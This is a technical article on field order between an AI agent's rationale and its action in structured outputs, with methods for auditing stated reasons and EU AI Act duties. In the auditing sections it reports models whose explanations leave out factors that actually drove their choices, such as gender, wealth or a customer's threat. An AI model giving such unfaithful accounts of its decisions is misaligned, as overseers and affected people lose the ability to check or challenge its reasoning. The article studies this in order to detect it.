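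When fields were sorted alphabetically, their order depended on their names. In the forum thread *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer wanted Gemini 1.5 Flash to reason about a slide before categorizing it, but the model wrote "primary_categories" before "reasoning". Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" reversed the order. Another user suggested adding prefixes to make the names "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories". The problem was harder to spot in JT's example in *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, where the model wrote "country_of_origin_iso_code" before "country_of_origin_reasoning". Alphabetical order would put "action" before "rationale" but "justification" before "verdict", so some developers would have got the reasons first by chance.

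Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The change also covers requests sent through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface.

It is less clear whether the fix extends to tool calls. Castillo's workaround for the old sorting never worked for those. In December 2025, raghav-malik-bst reported in *Gemini Function Calling does not respect response schema field ordering* that a tool's arguments, declared as alpha, beta, gamma, came back as beta, gamma, alpha, which is neither the declared order nor alphabetical. This is one user's report, and it doesn't name the model. But a refund agent would probably use a tool call, since Google's current guide recommends function calling for actions and structured outputs for final answers.

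### Current rules and remaining traps

OpenAI requires the model to write fields in the order the schema lists them. The math example in its guide puts an explanation before the result of each step, and the final answer last. OpenAI's older JSON mode doesn't enforce an order.

Users have still reported problems. In *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs*, a developer describes output that ignored the schema's order despite the strict setting. In *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, another developer found that the model followed the schema's order but suspected that OpenAI's testing page sometimes changed that order when saving the schema.

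Anthropic's rule has an exception that can reverse a record. Claude writes all the required fields first, in schema order, and then the optional ones. A developer might reasonably make the rationale optional, since the scaffold can pay a refund without it:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string"},
    "action": {"type": "string", "enum": ["grant", "refuse"]}
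  },
  "required": ["action"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema lists the rationale first, but Claude will write the action first because "rationale" isn't on the required list. Adding it fixes this. OpenAI's structured outputs prevent this mistake by requiring every field to be on that list.

The programming language can also change the order before the schema reaches the provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish Go examples that store a schema's fields in a map, and Go's standard JSON encoder sorts map keys alphabetically. A refund schema encoded this way would have "action" before "rationale", and a provider that kept the schema's order would produce an action-first record. Google's Java examples use a HashMap, which doesn't guarantee any order. Python dictionaries keep the order in which the developer added the fields.

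Developers who run open models on their own servers depend on the server's decoding library to enforce field order. In *Does LMFE_STRICT_JSON_FIELD_ORDER not work?*, a user of vLLM, a widely used open-source server, turned on a setting meant to do this, but the model could still write its response before its reasoning. A later post in the thread reports that the server sometimes produced invalid JSON too, so the fault may go beyond field order.

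### Ways to combine a rationale with an action

The field order is only one part of an agent's design. The table compares five common designs for a model without a thinking trace:

| Design | What the choice of action can draw on | Extra tokens | Delay before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought, then action | Prompt, history and the new thought | The thought, at every step | Time to write the thought |
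| Free text, then a structured action | Prompt, history and the free text | The text, often longer than a field | Time to write the text |
| Reason argument in a tool call | Prompt and history for the choice of tool; also the reason for later arguments | A short reason | Time to write the reason |
| Action, then explanation | Prompt and history | The explanation | None, if the scaffold acts at once |
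| Explanation in a separate call | Prompt and history | The explanation, plus a second reading of the conversation | None |

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues had a model write a thought, then an action, and then read the result before writing the next thought. Each action depends on the newest thought, and on earlier ones if the scaffold keeps them.

Yao and colleagues also tested the same model, PaLM-540B, without the thoughts. In a text game about household tasks, its success rate with the best of six prompts was 71% with thoughts and 45% without. On questions that required looking up several facts, it got 27.4% right with thoughts and 25.7% without. Thoughts could therefore help a 2022 model, though sometimes by very little. These tests don't show the effect of order, because no condition put the thoughts after the actions.

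**Free text, then a structured action**

In the bomb-defusing benchmark from Parekh and colleagues, the model writes its reasoning and then a single action, such as a click or a message to its partner. This follows ReAct, but XML tags separate the reasoning from the action. Together, the two can use up to 1,000 tokens. The benchmark uses neither tool calling nor constrained decoding. The tags let the scaffold find the action while the model reasons in ordinary prose. A developer could add constrained decoding for the action alone, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their trigger token.

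The reasoning and the action share a limit of 1,000 tokens, and the scaffold treats any error as a decision to wait. A model that used all 1,000 tokens on reasoning would presumably lose its turn.

At the benchmark's rate of about 4,000 tokens a minute, a 40-token rationale delays the action by roughly 0.6 seconds, and a full 1,000-token response takes about 15 seconds. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice the first delay, but on a bomb timer, even small delays add up over many turns. On bombs with a single puzzle, the models succeeded 9.5% of the time when the clock kept running and 24.4% of the time when the researchers stopped the clock during writing and made the players take turns. Only part of that gap can come from the written reasoning, because the models also spent time writing messages, and taking turns changes the game in other ways.

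A tool call normally begins with the tool's name, so the model chooses the tool before it writes any arguments. In the streaming example in Anthropic's *Thinking*, the call opens with the name and an empty set of arguments, which the model then fills in. Suppose a refund agent has a tool called issue_refund that takes two arguments, "reason" and "amount", in that order. By the time the agent writes its reason, it has already chosen to issue a refund instead of refusing or escalating. The reason can still affect the amount.

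In the earlier headphones example, such an agent would grant the refund at the action-first rate of 45%, even though "reason" is the first argument. To put the reason before the decision, the developer could offer one tool, decide_refund, with the arguments "reason", "decision" and "amount". Asking the agent to write a sentence giving its reason before the tool call would also work.

A schema with alternative record types can have the same problem. In a content-moderation example in Google's 2025 announcement and current guide, the model must return one of two records. The spam record starts with "reason", described as the reason why the content is considered spam, followed by the type of spam. The other record starts with "summary", followed by whether the content is safe. Both put text before a classification, but the model chooses between them when it writes the first field name. Once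 it has written "reason", constrained decoding leaves only the spam record available. A refund schema whose two records started with "refund_reason" and "refusal_reason" would also make the model decide before it gave any reasons.

Putting the explanation after the action uses about as many tokens as putting it before, but lets the scaffold act sooner. OpenAI notes that a program can read a tool's arguments as the model generates them, so the shop could send the refund while the model is still writing its explanation. If it did, no one could check the explanation before the money leaves.

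Anthropic automatically adds a description of the required format to Claude's instructions, so the prospect of having to explain an action can affect which action Claude chooses, even if the developer's prompt never mentions an explanation.

When the explanation is requested in a separate call, the model first returns only the action, and the scaffold carries it out. The scaffold then sends back the conversation, including the action, and asks the model why it chose that action. If the original prompt didn't mention an explanation, neither the explanation nor the prospect of giving one can affect the action.

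This design also lets the developer request explanations only when someone needs them. Suppose a shop decides 10,000 refunds a month, each after a 3,000-token conversation, and an explanation takes 40 tokens. Including an explanation in every record adds 400,000 output tokens. Asking separately about 200 refunds adds 8,000, but the model has to process at least 600,000 input tokens again. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and may charge even less for text they have recently processed.

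### When a thinking trace comes first

The table above changes for a reasoning model, because its trace normally comes before every visible field. If t is the trace, r the rationale and a the action, the two orders are

Rationale-first: p(t | x) × p(r | x, t) × p(a | x, t, r)

Action-first: p(t | x) × p(a | x, t) × p(r | x, t, a).

The action depends on the reasoning trace in both field orders, so putting the rationale first may add tokens and delay while only summarizing a decision the model has already made.

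Suppose the trace determines the decision in 95% of runs, and the 17-point order effect from the earlier example remains in the other 5%. Swapping the fields then changes the overall refund rate by 0.05 × 17 = 0.85 points. This assumes that the order doesn't affect the trace, but it might, because a description of the format can be in the model's context while it generates the trace.

Anthropic's constrained decoding applies the schema to Claude's final response but not to its thinking, so a Claude model can reason at length before filling in even the strictest record.

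But turning on thinking doesn't guarantee that every action follows a reasoning trace. Current Claude models decide how much to think and may skip it on a simple request. An action-first record could therefore follow several pages of reasoning for one customer and none for the next. The newest models hide the text of their thinking by default, but the presence or absence of an empty thinking block in the response still shows whether the model thought.

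Forcing a tool call can also remove the trace. Developers sometimes require the model to use a particular tool so that it can't reply with ordinary text. On Claude models that accept this setting, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. The order of the arguments then matters as it would for a model without a trace. Several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject forced tool calls.

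Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, short notes for the person watching about what the model has just found and what it will do next. Each update comes immediately before the tool call it introduces, so it resembles a rationale-first field that the developer didn't have to design. But the model can leave the update out, and when it does write one, the developer sees only a summary.

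On recent Claude models, asking for detailed reasoning in a field can make the request fail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" field, in JSON output or a tool's input, as a common cause of refusals for trying to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has written nothing, and advises changing the prompt instead of trying another model. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. OpenAI's 2024 advice, by contrast, was to give the model a reasoning field to work in. With these Claude models, the working belongs in the model's own reasoning trace, and the rationale field is for a brief explanation to the reader.

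A trace also matters when the explanation comes in a separate call, because the model may no longer have its earlier reasoning. Recent Claude models keep thinking from earlier turns if the scaffold sends it back. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't, so when the developer asks a follow-up question about a refund, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning that led to the refund. Switching models can have the same effect. If Claude Fable 5.1 makes the decision and the developer asks the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 to explain it, Opus has to work from the visible conversation because it can't read Fable's thinking.

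Nobody appears to have published a test that swaps the two fields in the same model with thinking on and then off. Devasier swapped the fields in Qwen3-8B only with thinking on, and Madur varied thinking but not the order. The expectation that a thinking trace makes field order less important therefore rests mainly on the studies of when models commit to an action. Outside researchers can't easily run the full test on the most capable models, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't let them turn thinking off.

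## Testing and auditing an agent's stated reasons

An auditor who reads the rationale for a refund in the shop's log can compare "34 days" with the delivery record, check whether the customer's message mentions the fault, and decide whether the policy allows a refund on those grounds. These checks work for either field order. They show whether the stated reasons justify the refund, but not whether the agent granted it for those reasons.

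A rationale is not guaranteed to explain accurately why the model chose an action, whether the model writes it before or after the action. Its wording can influence the action only if the model writes it first, and even then the model may already have decided in a thinking trace. When the rationale comes first, an auditor can look for records where its wording evidently had no influence, such as a rationale that recommends refusal followed by "grant".

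### What to log

An auditor can draw even these limited conclusions only if the log shows how the model produced the record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes made by users. An audit of stated reasons needs some further details:

| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw output, saved before parsing | The parsed record may show the developer's field order instead of the model's. |
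| Schema as the provider received it | A library may have reordered the fields, or the developer may have made the rationale optional. |
| Exact model version and settings | A test on another version may not apply to this decision. |
| Whether a thinking trace came first | The model may have chosen the action before writing either field. |
| Full prompt and conversation | Earlier rationales and tool results may have influenced the action. |
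| Time of the action and of the explanation | The explanation may come from a later call, or from another model. |
| Failed attempts and retries | An earlier attempt may have contained a different decision. |

### A test for an order effect

A log shows what the agent did with the rationale and the action in one order. To find out what it would have done in the other order, the developer has to rerun the same requests, with the refund tool disconnected so that no money moves. A basic test runs each request four times, twice with the rationale first and twice with the action first. Everything else stays the same, and each run starts a new conversation.

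Suppose the shop tests 200 different requests, and the agent grants 62% of them with the rationale first and 45% with the action first. The difference is 17 percentage points. If we treat the two orders as separate samples of 200 independent cases, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% interval is 0.17 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about 7 to 27 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

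Because both orders use the same requests, the developer can do better by comparing the decisions in pairs. Suppose 44 requests get a refund only when the rationale comes first, and 10 get one only when the action comes first. The net change is 34 requests, which is again 17 points, but the standard error is now

√(44 + 10 − 34² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.035,

and the interval narrows to about 10 to 24 points. Pairing helps here because most requests get the same decision in both orders.

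In this example, swapping the fields changed 54 decisions, or 27%. Some of them would have changed anyway, and the second run in each order shows how many. Let p be the probability of a refund for a particular request with the rationale first, and q the probability with the action first. Two rationale-first runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two action-first runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For one run in each order, the probability of disagreement is

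p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is ordinary variation, averaged over the two orders, and the second is the square of the order effect. If 15% of decisions change when the developer repeats either order, the remaining 12% estimates the average of (p − q)². Its square root is about 35 points, twice the overall difference of 17 points, so the order must affect some requests much more than others or push some in opposite directions. This calculation can reveal an order effect even when the two overall refund rates are identical.

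### Why repeated runs are not extra cases

A developer with only 10 requests could run each one 20 times with the justification before the decision and 20 times with it after, which would give 200 decisions for each order. All the runs of the headphones request would share the same customer, fault and missed deadline, so they would accurately measure how the agent handles that request but not how it handles one for a cracked phone.

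If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same request, then N runs, with m runs per request, carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

single runs of different requests. A 15% rate of change between repeats, at the refund rates in the example, implies a ρ of about 0.7. The 200 runs are then worth only 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.7), or about 14, independent cases. Treating the orders as separate samples, the interval around the 17-point difference would stretch from about −19 to 53.

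The remedy is to average each request's runs within each order, calculate one difference per request between justifying first and choosing first, and base the interval on those differences. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of requests, not runs. Extra runs make each difference more precise, but only extra requests show how the effect varies across the shop's customers. Two hundred requests written from one template, or sent by one customer, wouldn't be independent either.

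A test with 200 requests can also miss a small effect. In the earlier example of a reasoning model, changing the order of the reason and the decision changed the refund rate by 0.85 percentage points. With separate samples, the developer would need about 25,000 requests for each order before a 95% interval around a difference of that size excluded zero. For a shop that decides 10,000 refund requests a month, that difference is 85 refunds.

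### Editing the request

The order test shows whether the fields' positions matter, but not whether the stated reasons are true. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test the reasons by editing the input. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills, but never gender.

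The full method has four steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's symptoms.
2. The helper writes new versions of the question, each with one concept removed or changed.
3. The tested model answers every version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The helper identifies which concepts each explanation presents as influential.

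The real effect of a concept is the average change in the model's answers when the concept changes. For an original question x and an edited version x′, the change is

Σ P(y | x′) × log[P(y | x′) / P(y | x)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It equals zero if the edit leaves every probability the same. The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as influential. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the real and implied effects across the concepts, so it runs from −1 to 1. As each question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

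They tested three older models on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the scores, with 90% intervals in parentheses:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

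The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the results for individual concepts are more useful to an auditor. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. But when the question didn't mention the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had a real effect of 0.64, the largest of any concept in the question, and an implied effect of zero. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model cautious when a question mentioned a social identity, a reason its explanations left out.

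A model can score well even if its explanations leave out something important. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which did affect its answer. But they almost never mentioned wealth, which also had a substantial effect. The auditor should therefore check the results for each concept.

Changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to medical records, one edit made a patient 30 to 39 years old, but the record still said she had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer to such a record may reflect the contradiction instead of the patient's age. The same could happen if a developer changed the headphones request from 34 days to 24 but kept the customer's apology for missing the deadline. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest changing related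 concepts together.

For the refund agent, the concepts could be the delivery date, the reported fault, the missing proof and the threat of a bad review. In the earlier example, the threat raised the rationale-first refund rate from 62% to 83%, though no rationale mentioned it. Removing the threat gives a real effect, using natural logarithms, of

0.62 × ln(0.62 / 0.83) + 0.38 × ln(0.38 / 0.17) ≈ 0.12,

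while the implied effect is zero. The test would catch this omission.

Matton and colleagues had the models reason before answering, so their results don't compare the two orders. A developer could compare them by running the same original and edited requests with the fields in each order. With 30 requests, five versions of each (the original and one edit for each of four concepts), and 50 runs of every version in both orders, this takes 30 × 5 × 50 × 2 = 15,000 runs. The developer should compare the real and implied effects separately, because the order may change either one. If the threat had no effect on the action-first agent, a rationale that left it out would be accurate. The agent's faithfulness score could then rise even though its explanations mentioned nothing new.

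### Predicting the next decision

Editing the request works well when the auditor already suspects a particular factor, such as the threat. The test by Mayne and colleagues, in which observer models predict a decision on a related case with and without the explanation, needs no suspect. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. If A is the share of correct predictions, that is

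(A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation).

A score of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that explanations misled the observer on balance.

To avoid impossible combinations, the researchers took the related cases for six of their seven tasks from real datasets, each differing from the original in at most two details. In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a sales employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that the employee had recently joined, while Claude's emphasized low pay for someone of that age and education. The employee in the related case had worked there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Claude predicted they would leave. All five observers predicted both decisions correctly from each model's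 own explanation, but got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

The score also depends on the observer. When the tested model gave the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Part of the benefit therefore came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too much change. The two most accurate observers gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A comparison of field orders should use the same observers for both orders.

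An auditor might not gain much from access to the thinking trace. For the Qwen 3 models, visible explanations led to better predictions than the thinking traces did. The traces were about five times as long, which may have made the important factors harder to find.

To run this test in both orders, a developer could pair the headphones request with a similar one that includes a photo of the fault. The agent would decide both requests by writing the rationale first, then decide both again by choosing the action first. If it instead decided one request in each order, a difference caused by the order could be mistaken for a sign that the agent's explanation was misleading.

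Suppose reading the rationale raises an observer's correct predictions from 70% to 82% in the rationale-first order, and from 74% to 82% in the action-first order. The scores are then 12/30, or 40%, and 8/26, or 31%. Rationales add more information in the rationale-first order, but observers who have read them predict the agent equally well in both orders. The developer should therefore report the accuracies as well as the scores.

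Inconsistency also limits how well anyone can predict an agent. If the action-first agent grants the related request 45% of the time, the best possible prediction is "refuse", which is right 55% of the time. A low score for the action-first order might therefore reflect inconsistent decisions rather than poor explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly. Predicting each model's most common answer to every case would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of about 35%. The same-order repeats in the order test can be used to make a similar estimate.

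### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties on logging and explanation apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. A shop's refund agent would probably be exempt from these duties, but an agent that screens job applicants could be subject to them.

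High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, includes the purposes of the logs, which are to help identify risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring of the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require a rationale or a record of the order in which a model wrote its output.

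Companies that provide high-risk systems and organizations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months may be too short for a later audit of the agent's reasons, particularly if the provider has withdrawn the model by then and nobody can rerun the tests.

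Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in most of the listed fields. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

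These duties have different start dates. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a July amendment, postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

The Article 86 right may have little practical effect yet. The amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new start date, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86, so a hiring agent in use today might not have to comply with that article.

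Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86's right may have limited practical impact because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent one.

None of these provisions specifies when the reasons have to be written. Article 86 requires the organization that made the decision to explain it, but doesn't require the model to write the explanation. A rationale written after the action could therefore be acceptable, while one written first could fall short if it left out a main element of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A job applicant rejected mainly because of age would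 find that hard if the stated reason was a lack of experience, whether the agent wrote that reason before or after the decision.
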